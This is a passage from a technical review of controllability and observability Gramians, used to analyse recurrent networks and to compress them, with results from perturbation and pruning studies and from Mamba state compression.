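Here $J_{CV}$ is the block of the Jacobian that describes how visual activity changes cognitive activity, and $\Phi$ carries a disturbance forward within the cognitive area alone. This matrix describes small deviations from one run, as Kawano and Scherpen's differential Gramians do, but unlike theirs it sums over pulses at every earlier time, so the energy interpretation still holds for small displacements.

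The Gramian depends on both the size of a signal and the direction along which it arrives. Eisen and colleagues illustrate this with two linear areas, where control took much less energy when signals of the same size arrived along a direction in which activity decays slowly.

The formula treats the driving area as an outside controller that can take any values, so it leaves out the loop from the visual area to the cognitive area and back. Suppose two linear units each keep half of their own value and pass 0.4 of it to the other. The formula gives 0.21 for the influence of unit 1 on unit 2. If we instead disturb unit 1 once and let the whole network run, unit 2's squared responses add up to 1.02, because the disturbance passes back and forth between the units. A perturbation experiment measures this second quantity, whereas the formula measures how much unit 1 could affect unit 2 if someone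 held unit 1 at chosen values.

Using a horizon of ten time steps during the second delay, Eisen and colleagues found three patterns:

- On average, the visual area could drive the cognitive area more easily than the reverse. This held for the trace of the Gramian, which measures overall ease, and for its smallest eigenvalue, which measures the hardest direction.
- The visual area's influence was greatest just after the cue and fell towards the middle of the delay. The cognitive area's influence peaked slightly later.
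- Both influences were larger late in training than early in training.

The growth over training is hard to interpret by itself. The experimenters initialized the connections between areas to small values, and the trace rises with the square of those values. The network probably had to strengthen the path from the visual area to the cognitive area to solve the task at all. A trace also depends on the choice of coordinates, so comparing the two directions assumes that one unit of activity means the same in both areas. The change during the delay is better evidence because the weights stay fixed during a trial, so only the operating point can have changed the Gramian.

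Eisen and colleagues conclude that the visual area's influence shortly after the cue is especially important for the task. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they did not test whether reducing that influence worsens performance.

In the same study, the trained network's activity occupied about 13.5 of its 128 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance. The average Jacobian had a ratio of about 106. This second ratio provides little information about the task, because every unit in this network decays towards rest on its own, and a network that did nothing else would have a ratio of 128.

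### Accurate predictions from inaccurate Jacobians

Eisen and colleagues obtained these Gramians from Jacobians, without perturbing the network. They wanted a method that would work on brain recordings, where no weights are available, so they estimated the Jacobians from recorded states alone and checked the estimates against the exact Jacobians calculated from the weights.

Their estimator is a second neural network that takes a state and returns a full Jacobian matrix. Integrating the Jacobian along a line between two states gives the difference between the rates of change at those states, which is enough to predict how the trajectory continues. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises nonzero integrals of the estimated Jacobian around closed loops, because a true Jacobian always integrates to zero around a closed loop. Without this penalty, many wrong Jacobians fit the data,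 since a trajectory shows how the system responds only along the path it takes.

For comparison, they trained a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), which learns the rate of change itself, and then differentiated the trained model. The table shows the fit on the two-area network with 5 per cent noise in the training data. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

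| | Predicted states, $R^2$ | Jacobians, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Jacobian estimate | 0.998 | 0.68 |
| Neural ODE | 0.997 | −0.003 |

The neural ODE predicted the next ten states almost perfectly, yet its derivatives gave essentially no information about the network's response to a disturbance. Eisen and colleagues use the function $\cos(nx)/n$ to explain how this can happen. As $n$ grows, the function approaches zero everywhere, but its slope still ranges from −1 to 1. But a neural ODE with wider layers, trained with 10 per cent noise, came close to the direct method.

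Noise can help because it pushes the recorded states off their usual path, which reveals some of what a deliberate perturbation would. The direct estimate had an $R^2$ of 0.59 with 1 per cent noise and was better with 5 per cent.

An $R^2$ of 0.68 leaves about a third of the variation in the Jacobians unexplained. The estimated Gramians still reproduced all three patterns from the exact ones, presumably because a trace averages over many entries and time steps. Eisen and colleagues trust the broad trends but advise caution when comparing single time points.

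A simpler model fitted to a network's hidden states can match the trajectories well and still give inaccurate Gramians. If the weights are available, differentiating or perturbing the original network avoids this problem.

### Steering the network to a wrong answer

Eisen and colleagues then used the Jacobians to control the network. On trials where the cue indicated one colour, they tried to make the network report a chosen incorrect colour by adding inputs to the visual area only. Their controller linearises the network around a planned trajectory, improves the inputs, and repeats. Its target was the average hidden state from trials in which the chosen colour was correct. The network reported the chosen colour almost as often with the estimated Jacobians as with the exact ones, and far more often than with the neural ODE's Jacobians.

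This experiment intervened on the full nonlinear network, so it shows that the visual area can change the network's answer, which a local Gramian cannot establish. But the controller had a separate channel into each of the 64 visual units, while the task supplies only ten input channels. The controller could also use large inputs with little penalty, because the penalty on input was a hundredth of the penalty on missing the target. The experiment therefore does not show that a sequence of colours and cues could produce the same error.

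It also does not test the Gramians, because the controller used the Jacobians directly. A direct test would compare the energy the controller needed for a small displacement of the cognitive area with the least input energy for that displacement, calculated from $W^{-1}$.

### A trained model and the circuit it imitates

The neural ODE failed on the 128-unit network, but it does not fail on small systems. Eisen and colleagues found that its Jacobians reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 on an oscillator with two variables. In *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, Islam and Bhadani (2026) studied a system of that size and compared Gramians of the trained model with those of the system that produced its training data.

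Islam and Bhadani modeled a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor in series. The circuit's state consists of the capacitor voltage $V$ and the current $i$, and its output is $V$. The model had three hidden layers of 64 tanh units. These layers compute the state's rate of change and retain nothing from one moment to the next, so only $V$ and $i$ persist. They trained the model on 1,500 noisy trajectories with starting values between −1 and 1.

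They did not compute the Gramians in those two variables. They expanded the state into five features, $i$, $V$, $i^2$, $iV$ and $V^2$, and used finite differences with a perturbation of 0.05. The five eigenvalues of each matrix were:

| Gramian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, circuit | 5.782 | 1.269 | 0.348 | 0.145 | 0.024 |
| Controllability, model | 5.815 | 1.275 | 0.347 | 0.145 | 0.024 |
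| Observability, circuit | 2.659 | 0.295 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Observability, model | 2.703 | 0.299 | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

No pair differs by more than 2 per cent. Islam and Bhadani interpret the positive eigenvalues as support for local controllability and observability, and the close match as a sign that the model preserves both properties.

The five eigenvalues do not represent five independent quantities, because no input can change $i^2$ without changing $i$. For the circuit's two variables, with the source voltage as input, the Lyapunov equations give controllability eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5 and observability eigenvalues of 1.39 and 0.36. The five eigenvalues in the table depend on the choice of features as well as on the circuit.

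The controllability comparison has a deeper problem. The source voltage was 1 volt in every training trajectory. The circuit's equation for the current is

$$\frac{di}{dt} = -V - i + V_{\text{in}},$$

and a model that ignores $V_{\text{in}}$ and always adds 1 fits such data as well as the correct equation does. The controllability Gramian of that model would be zero, since changing the voltage would do nothing. The training data therefore cannot explain a match to within 1 per cent on the leading eigenvalue if the perturbed variable was the voltage. Either the modellers built the input path into the model, or they perturbed something else, such as the starting state. The paper gives the size of the perturbation but does not specify the variable. Varying the voltage during training and testing would settle the matter.

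The observability measurement does not have this problem, because the starting states covered a whole square of values and so showed how the circuit responds to changes in either variable. The close match in observability is good evidence that the model's response to a disturbance fades in the same way as the circuit's. The evidence would be stronger if the eigenvectors matched too, since two matrices can have the same eigenvalues even when the largest one corresponds to a different direction in each.

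The neural ODE's Jacobians failed badly on the larger network, so it is useful to compare a learned model's Gramians with those of its target. This check requires a target whose Gramians can be computed, which a language model does not have.

### Neurons that carry a signal without affecting it

A unit can closely track the contents of a memory without influencing them. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) built such units into a trained network and perturbed them.

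The network stored two bits. Positive and negative pulses on two input channels set each bit, and the network had to hold the current values until the next pulse. Its recurrent weights had rank two, so the units communicated through only two numbers. With one such number, $\kappa$, the structure is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i h_i, \qquad \text{recurrent input to unit } i = m_i\,\kappa.$$

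The weight $n_i$ sets how much unit $i$ contributes to the shared number, and $m_i$ sets how strongly unit $i$ responds to it. A unit with a large $m_i$ and $n_i = 0$ reflects the stored bit without helping to store it. Dinc and colleagues call such units redundant.

The one-bit memory from the earlier sections, $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t)+u(t))$, illustrates the consequence for the Gramians. We add a follower unit, $g(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t))$, and keep $h$ as the output. Both units start in the lower state.

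| | Memory unit $h$ | Follower $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability entry, input pulse of 2, 20 steps | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Output energy after raising the unit by 1, 20 steps | 62 | 0 |

Apart from a one-step delay, the follower is as controllable as the memory unit, but it is completely unobservable. The two would look almost interchangeable in a principal component analysis of the activity, or to an experimenter looking for units whose activity matches the stored bit.

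Dinc and colleagues added 100 redundant units to the trained network. They then added random connections among all the units, with roughly twice the spread of the trained weights, so that the redundant units sent signals to the others. Perturbing the original units changed the stored bits, but perturbing the redundant units did not. When the perturbation of the redundant units ended, the network quickly returned to its original memory state.

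In terms of Gramians, this measures the observability of two groups of units, with the stored bits as the output. The redundant group is highly controllable, because the inputs that set the bits also set its activity, but it is barely observable. Running the network showed that the redundant units did not matter, at least for perturbations of the size used. A diagram of the weights would have suggested otherwise, because the random connections densely linked the two groups in both directions. Dinc and colleagues note that strong enough random connections could overwhelm the memory altogether.

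The experimenters, rather than training, introduced the redundant units. Dinc and colleagues examined networks trained to store three bits and found few units, if any, that reflected the bits without contributing to them, and some that did neither. The contribution weights, response weights and input weights were strongly correlated across units, with coefficients of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97 for the three pairs.

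Those correlations indicate how far apart the two rankings are in such a network. Consider a discrete-time version with a single shared number $\kappa$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes at the operating point. The Jacobian is $Dmn^\top/N$. After one step every disturbance lies along $Dm$, so the controllability Gramian concentrates on $Dm$ at all later steps. Only the disturbance's component along $n$ affects the next step. If the output is $\kappa$, the observability Gramian is a multiple of $nn^\top$.

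When the slopes are similar across units, the angle between the most controllable and most observable directions roughly equals the angle between $m$ and $n$. For weights that average zero, a correlation of 0.87 corresponds to 30 degrees and a correlation of 0.97 to 14 degrees. Ranking directions by variance would therefore work fairly well in these trained networks but fail for the units added by hand.

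The experiment shows that a unit can carry a signal and have no effect on it, but it is not evidence that training on a single small task produces many such units. A network trained on several tasks may have more, if training on one task produces activity that is not needed for another, but experiments on the flip-flop networks cannot show this.

### Silencing one neuron at a time

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) gives evidence that training alone can separate activity from influence. Hawes and Nolan used reinforcement learning to train an agent with 512 recurrent units to move along a track 200 units long and stop in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105. At each step the agent chose to stop or go, and its speed varied at random. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to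 keep track of its position by adding up its speed.

To measure each neuron's influence, Hawes and Nolan ran full trials at a constant speed and set one neuron's recurrent output to zero throughout, while leaving its connection to the output layers intact. They defined the neuron's displacement score as the resulting shift in the most likely stopping position.

Neurons with similar activity had very different scores, both among neurons whose activity followed position closely and among those with large weights in the leading principal components. Hawes and Nolan could shift the stopping position predictably using fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons (at most ten) when they chose them by their effects on behaviour. They needed more when they chose neurons by principal component weights alone.

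That comparison is partly circular, because Hawes and Nolan selected neurons for their effect on stopping and then measured stopping. But the scores came from removing single neurons at one fixed speed, and they predicted the effects of silencing several neurons together, or of multiplying their outputs by a factor instead of removing them.

The displacement score is close to an observability measurement, but the neuron's own activity sets the size of the perturbation. To first order, the score is the sum over the trial of the neuron's activity at each step times the effect of a unit change in that activity on the stopping position. A neuron that never fires scores zero, however strong its outgoing connections are. The score therefore combines activity with influence, as the Hankel singular values do, whereas the observability Gramian measures influence alone.

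This gives the score the practical advantage of not depending on a neuron's scale. The neurons in this network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so we can rescale a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, as in a linear network, without changing what the network does. Rescaling changes the neuron's variance, and so its weight in the principal components, but not its displacement score, because removing the neuron removes the same signal. Some of the disagreement between scores and principal component weights may come from these arbitrary differences in scale. Ranking neurons by the product of their activity and gradient would show how much.

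The score also has limitations. A neuron that makes stopping more likely everywhere, without moving the peak, scores zero. When two positions are almost equally likely, the peak can jump from one to the other, so a small change in the network can produce a large score. The score is also measured at a single constant speed, so it covers only one operating trajectory.

High-variance directions affected behaviour in this network. When Hawes and Nolan held the first two principal components at values typical of positions far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track. When they held them at values typical of the zone or just before it, the agent stopped at every position. These two directions were therefore strongly driven and observable. The sixth component accounted for 4.1 per cent of the variance, yet holding it at zero cut reward on uncued trials by 93 per cent.

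Another of Hawes and Nolan's experiments comes closest to a controllability run. They moved the agent at constant speed, changed the speed input for a single step, and recorded how the state moved along the two directions that the recurrent weights drive most strongly. Immediately after the pulse, the network's estimate of the agent's position was too high or too low by an amount that depended on that position. One step later the estimate was close to correct. When they reduced the recurrent weights to rank two before that second step, the error remained. In a two-dimensional version of the task, the error was below 0.2 units of activity in the full network and above 1.0 in the reduced one.

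A controllability Gramian would record the size of this response but not the correction. Suppose a pulse should shift the position estimate by 1, and the state moves by 1.5 at the first step and by 1 at each of the next nine. The squares add up to 11.25, compared with 10 for a network that makes no error. This total does not show that other directions removed the error. Those directions appear in the observability Gramian, because changing the state along them alters the position estimate one step later.

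The correction mattered most at speeds outside the training range, so an analyst who drew all the input changes and operating points from ordinary training trials could rank the correcting directions too low. Hawes and Nolan tested their networks at half and double the usual speed, and a Gramian for such a network would also need runs at those speeds.

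## Removing low-ranked directions from trained networks

If a Gramian ranks the directions of a hidden state correctly, deleting the lowest-ranked ones should leave the network's outputs almost unchanged, while deleting the same number of high-ranked ones should change them a lot. The second test is needed because some networks have so much spare capacity that deleting almost any direction has little effect, in which case unchanged outputs after deleting the low-ranked directions are not evidence for the ranking.

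The test is cleanest when the network is not trained again after the deletion. Further training adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, so a network can recover even from a bad choice of directions. Recovery shows that a network of the smaller size can do the task, but not that the deleted directions were unimportant.

### Two ways to delete a direction

The simpler method is orthogonal projection. The analyst orthonormalizes the directions to keep, makes them the columns of a matrix $V$, and replaces $h$ with $\mu + VV^\top(h-\mu)$ after every step, where $\mu$ is the mean state. Holding the deleted components at their mean is safer than setting them to zero, a value they may never take.

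Balanced truncation instead uses one set of directions to measure the reduced state and another to reconstruct a full state from it. In the linear two-unit network from the earlier sections, the measuring direction lies 2 degrees from unit 1's axis, and the reconstructing direction lies 14 degrees from unit 2's. The table shows the result of reducing that network to one dimension and giving it a constant input of 1.

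| Direction kept | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both (full network) | None | 1.20 |
| Leading balanced direction | Balanced truncation | 1.10 |
| Leading balanced direction | Orthogonal projection | 0.72 |
| Top eigenvector of $Q$ | Orthogonal projection | 1.34 |
| Top eigenvector of $P$ | Orthogonal projection | 0.48 |
| Random direction, average | Orthogonal projection | 0.45 |

Orthogonal projection onto the balanced direction does worse here than ranking by observability alone. A poor result in a deletion test can therefore come from the projection rather than the ranking.

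### Pruning recurrent networks in 1996

In *A Pruning Method of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Nishida, Matsumoto and Yamamoto (1996) used balancing to prune trained recurrent networks, as an alternative to the largely empirical rules that earlier methods used to choose which hidden units to remove. They linearised the neurons' output function, applied Moore's balancing to the resulting linear system and removed its least controllable and observable part. They then converted the smaller system back into a nonlinear network and retrained it. In numerical tests, the method pruned hidden units successfully with little retraining.

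The small amount of retraining is weak evidence for the ranking, since a network that had lost something essential would probably have needed more. But even a perfect ranking would leave some retraining to do, because converting a linear system back into a nonlinear network changes what it computes. For example, putting a tanh on the leading balanced coordinate of the two-unit network gives

$$z(t+1) = \tanh(0.847\,z(t) + 0.410\,u(t)), \qquad y(t) = 0.410\,z(t).$$

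With a constant input of 1, the output is 0.33, compared with 0.59 for the full tanh network. If we first halve $z$ and double its readout weight, the linear model stays the same, but the output of the tanh version rises to 0.51 because the unit saturates later. Retraining corrects both this conversion error and the loss of directions, so we can't separate their effects using the final accuracy.

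### Feedforward image classifiers

A more recent experiment includes removing directions without retraining, but in feedforward networks. In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests*, Anis Hamadouche and Amir Hussain treat the layers of a network as time steps and each layer's activations as the state. Their controllability Gramian is the covariance of the activations over a data set. Their observability Gramian is the average of $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the layer. For each criterion, they kept the fewest directions whose eigenvalues add up to 99.99 per cent of the total.

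The experiments used networks with four hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The table lists the total number of hidden dimensions across all layers and the test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | MNIST dimensions | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 dimensions | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,024 | 96.60 | 4,608 | 54.45 |
| Projected, controllability only | 998 | 96.60 | 4,319 | 54.53 |
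| Projected, observability only | 661 | 96.60 | 2,199 | 54.52 |
| Projected, balanced | 277 | 96.00 | 1,339 | 53.71 |
| New network with the balanced widths | 277 | 95.45 | 1,339 | 54.44 |
| Neurons pruned to the balanced widths | 277 | 34.50 | 1,339 | 11.40 |
| Pruned neurons, then fine-tuning | 277 | 91.75 | 1,339 | 55.22 |

The projected networks keep their trained weights, so they directly test the effect of removing directions. On MNIST, removing 73 per cent of the directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or 12 of the 2,000 test images. The outputs changed more than the drop in accuracy suggests, since the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.199 to 0.254. Pruning whole neurons to the same widths severely damaged performance, so the choice of what to remove mattered.

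These results don't show that balancing beats a simpler ranking, because each criterion kept a different number of directions and no test used, for example, the top 277 principal components. Part of the reduction can also be found without a Gramian. The ten logits are linear functions of the last hidden layer, so at most ten of that layer's directions can affect them, and the balanced criterion kept exactly ten.

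Hamadouche and Hussain's main results come from new networks trained from scratch with the balanced widths. These networks have 73 per cent fewer parameters on MNIST and 83 per cent fewer on CIFAR-10, where they also run about three times faster. They reuse none of the directions, so their accuracy supports only the estimate of how many dimensions each layer needs. That support is limited because there is no comparison network of the same total size but different widths.

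Fine-tuning can hide the damage from a bad deletion. Pruning reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning then raised it to slightly above that of the full network.

A feedforward network uses each layer's directions only once per input. Removing a direction from a recurrent network affects every time step, so small errors can build up.

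### Shrinking linear recurrent layers during training

Linear recurrent layers have exact Gramians, and Chahine and colleagues use them to delete directions while the network is still learning. In most of their experiments, they pause up to four times during the first 10 per cent of training. At each pause they compute the Hankel singular values of every layer and keep the fewest directions whose values add up to a chosen share of the total. They remove the other directions by balanced truncation and continue training the smaller network.

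Removing low-ranked directions early in training works only if they stay unimportant. A theorem by Hermann Weyl limits how far any Hankel singular value can move in one training step, but the order of two values can still change gradually over many steps. In experiments, the order settled early and rarely changed afterwards.

The gains depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, shrinking the state from 384 dimensions to about 57 gave 84.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.2 for a network trained at that size from the start and 86.5 for the full network. Shrinking to about 93 dimensions gave 85.7 per cent and made training 1.5 times as fast. On MNIST images read as sequences, a network that shrank from 256 dimensions to about 13 reached 95.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 for one that started small. These figures average the best three of five runs. On the AAN and Pathfinder benchmarks, the size of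 the state made little difference and shrinking brought no advantage.

A control experiment supports the ranking itself. Chahine and colleagues reduced the state from 256 to 32 dimensions in four stages on the MNIST sequences, with ten runs for each rule:

- Deleting the directions with the smallest Hankel singular values caused almost no loss of accuracy until a small drop at the last stage.
- Deleting directions at random caused clear drops. The network partly recovered and ended slightly better than one that had 32 dimensions from the start.
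- Deleting the directions with the largest values caused severe damage, which the remaining 90 per cent of training did not repair.

Retraining erased the difference between good and bad choices in the pruned CIFAR-10 classifier, but not here. The experiment shows that Hankel singular values contain information about importance in a linear layer. It doesn't show that both Gramians are necessary, because none of the three rules used only one of them.

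Deletions after training give similar results. *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (2024) reports that removing 33 per cent of the states at random from S5 models, another family with linear updates, lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 points. In *AIRE-Prune*, Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026) removed an average of 60.8 per cent of the states from linear models without retraining, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.29 per cent. The two averages may cover different tasks, but the gap is too large for spare capacity alone to explain.

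Padhy and colleagues score each state by the total energy it adds to the impulse response. For a state with real eigenvalue $\lambda$, input weight $b$ and output weight $c$, this energy is $b^2c^2/(1-\lambda^2)$. The squared Hankel singular value of the same state on its own is $b^2c^2/(1-\lambda^2)^2$, which gives more weight to states with long memory.

### Layers whose dynamics depend on the input

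In models such as Mamba, a language model architecture with a recurrent state, the matrices of the linear update depend on the current input. Chahine and colleagues extend their method to Mamba by averaging the matrices over many inputs, computing the Gramians of the average system, and applying the resulting change of coordinates at every step. They trained Mamba to classify film reviews and reduced its state from 128 dimensions to an average of about 12. Training was about four times as fast as at full size, and accuracy was competitive.

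Removing random directions worked about as well as removing low-ranked ones, though the results varied more between runs. State size had little effect on accuracy in this task, so the experiment is a poor test of any ranking.

Averaging the matrices can also make a direction appear unreachable, because write weights of opposite sign cancel.

Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, avoid this cancellation by averaging products. In Mamba-2, each part of a layer keeps a matrix $H_t$ with 128 columns and updates it by

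$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t C_t,$$

leaving out a term that bypasses the state. The vector $B_t$ determines which of the 128 directions the current input writes to, and $C_t$ determines which directions the output reads. Both depend on the text. The number $a_t$ shrinks the whole state equally, so the analyst can rotate the 128 directions and drop some of them without disturbing the update.

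Their two Gramians are the averages of $B_tB_t^\top$ and $C_tC_t^\top$ over 4,096 tokens of text, which takes one forward pass and no perturbed runs. We can see what this ranking preserves by following an input from step $s$ to the output at step $t$. Apart from the shrinking, its effect is proportional to $C_t^\top B_s$. If reads and writes were independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C^\top B)^2\big] = \mathrm{tr}(W_oW_c) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

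where $W_c$ and $W_o$ are the two averages and $\sigma_i^2$ are the eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$. Keeping the largest $\sigma_i$ therefore preserves most of the typical connection between inputs and outputs. Shang and colleagues use orthogonal projection, which can lose more than the discarded $\sigma_i^2$, whereas the two-sided projection of balanced truncation would lose exactly that amount.

The experiments covered five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters, none of which were retrained. The table shows the average increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

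| Rule | Half the state kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced directions, same number in each layer | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Coordinates with the most output energy, same number in each layer | 1.5 | 19.2 |
| GHOST, which scores coordinates by both Gramians' diagonals | 1.6 | 111 |
| Balanced directions, more in layers with larger discarded $\sigma_i^2$ | 0.3 | 1.3 |

With the same number in each layer, balanced directions did much better than the best-scoring coordinates, so it helped to rotate the state before choosing what to delete. Shang and colleagues also tried random rotations and rankings based on only the writes or only the reads. The balanced ranking was the best or within 0.2 points of the best at every size, and the alternatives fell behind as the state got smaller. A single Gramian can therefore be enough for mild compression, but using both helps more when few directions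 remain.

The output depended on many more directions than the variance of these states alone would have suggested. One direction typically contained 87 to 93 per cent of the state's energy, but it was close to the average write vector, so it mostly stored a running mean of the text.

### Losses that perplexity hides

Shang and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in a 512-token text and tested whether the models could recall it. When a quarter of the state was kept, with the same number of directions in each layer, the models retained about 5 per cent of their original recall. Giving more directions to the layers that needed them raised this to 77 per cent. In the smallest model, two ways of dividing the same number of directions among the layers differed by 2 per cent in perplexity but sixfold in recall.

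Three of that model's 24 layers accounted for most of the recall. Reducing any one of them to 8 directions lowered recall by 0.34 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while doing the same to any other layer lowered it by at most 0.05. These three layers spread their importance over unusually many directions, so keeping only 8 removed more of what they used. Recall also depends on a particular read matching a particular earlier write, which the averages of $B_tB_t^\top$ and $C_tC_t^\top$ do not capture. A deletion test therefore needs to measure rare but important behaviour separately from average prediction.

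### A ranking that changes with the text

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, finds that a single fixed ranking has limits of its own. In the first version of Mamba, each channel has 16 separate state variables, or modes, and its output is a sum of their contributions $m_i(t)$ and a term that bypasses the state. Deleting a set $D$ of modes from one layer changes that layer's output by a total squared amount of exactly

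$$\sum_{i\in D}\sum_{j\in D} G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_t m_i(t)\,m_j(t).$$

The terms with $i \neq j$ can greatly affect the error. If two modes contribute 5 and −5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either alone gives a squared error of 25. A ranking that scores modes separately does not account for such cancellations.

Bhattacharya deleted half the modes of a 130-million-parameter model in several ways, without retraining:

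| Rule for choosing the modes to keep | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep all | 12.38 |
| Most output energy on separate calibration text | 14.16 |
| Largest Hankel-type score from each mode's two Gramians | 14.52 |
| Random | 127 |
| Most output energy in the text being scored | 11.84 |

The Hankel-type score was far better than random choice but slightly worse than output energy. It was also worse than output energy in the four larger models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. This is evidence against using Gramians to score the existing modes, but it doesn't test balanced truncation, which would mix the modes before deleting any.

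Choosing modes separately for each 1,024-token stretch of text gave the best results, even better than keeping all the modes. However, the modes were chosen using the same text on which they were scored. When Bhattacharya chose them from the first half of each stretch and scored the second half, the advantage over a fixed ranking shrank to 25 per cent of its original size in this model and 18 per cent in a larger one. The important modes change with the text, but recent text only partly predicts how.

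Most of the change comes from the write vector $B_t$. Fixing it at its average almost removed the advantage of choosing modes separately for each stretch, whereas fixing the step size, which sets how quickly the modes decay, had almost no effect. An analyst who averages Gramians over many texts may therefore delete a direction that is unimportant on average but essential for some texts.

### Curved surfaces instead of ranked directions

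A nonlinear recurrent network can also be reduced without ranking directions. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) look for a curved surface that attracts nearby trajectories and contains every trajectory that starts on it. They find a fixed point, linearise the network there and select the eigenvectors along which disturbances grow or decay most slowly. The surface, called a spectral submanifold, is tangent to these eigenvectors at the fixed point and curves away from them farther out. They fit polynomials to simulated trajectories to describe both the surface and the motion on it.

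One dimension was enough to describe a 100-unit network that chooses between two options. The reduced model includes both final states and the boundary between them, which a Gramian computed around one resting state cannot represent. Two dimensions were enough for a 100-unit network that generates sine waves, and the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz for the network. A 256-unit memory network also needed two dimensions. Its remembered angles lie along a closed loop, and the state drifts slowly along this loop towards a single stable point.

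These numbers can't be compared with the number of directions a Gramian ranking keeps. For example, a loop is one-dimensional, but a flat subspace needs at least two dimensions to contain it, and more if the loop bends out of a plane.

Marraffa and colleagues select directions by how slowly activity changes along them, regardless of how strongly inputs drive them or outputs depend on them. A slow direction that doesn't affect the readout would therefore remain in the model. The reduced model is also a new system they fitted to trajectories, so its accuracy doesn't show how the original network would behave if confined to the surface. That experiment would allow a direct comparison with a Gramian ranking.

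### Controls for a decisive test

A decisive test on a tanh network, GRU or LSTM would freeze the weights, keep the same number of directions under every rule, and measure the change in outputs on new sequences. None of the studies above did this with Gramians from perturbed runs. Shang and colleagues came closest, but the update in their models is linear in the state. The test needs at least these comparisons:

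- **Random directions.** They show how much deletion the network tolerates regardless of the ranking. One draw is not enough. In the linear two-unit network, about one random direction in thirty is at least as accurate as balanced truncation for a constant input.
- **Top principal components of task activity.** Random directions are easy to beat, because deleting half of them removes half the variance on average, while deleting the weakest half of the principal components may remove almost none. If a Gramian ranking only matches the principal components, its information about outputs has added nothing.
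- **The controllability Gramian alone.** It responds to chosen input changes, so its leading directions can differ from the principal components, which also reflect starting states and the network's own activity.
- **The observability Gramian alone.** It may keep sensitive directions that the task never uses. If it does as well as the balanced ranking, the controllability runs were unnecessary.

To compare the rankings fairly, the analyst should test each one with a projection that suits it, which for the balanced ranking means trying the two-sided projection as well as the orthogonal one. The analyst should also fix the scale of each unit before computing principal components.

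The comparison would be sharper in a network where we know which units the memory depends on. Dinc and colleagues added 100 units to a trained network, and these units followed the network's stored bits without affecting them. Principal components would tend to keep the activity of the added units, while a correct balanced ranking should put directions that involve only those units at the bottom. Deleting the added units should leave the memory intact, while deleting the units that store the bits should destroy it.

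The test would take little computation, since it needs no training and only 1,040 evaluations of the network. At each of ten sizes of reduced state, it would evaluate the network once for each of the four rankings (balanced, principal components and each Gramian alone) and once for each of 100 random draws.
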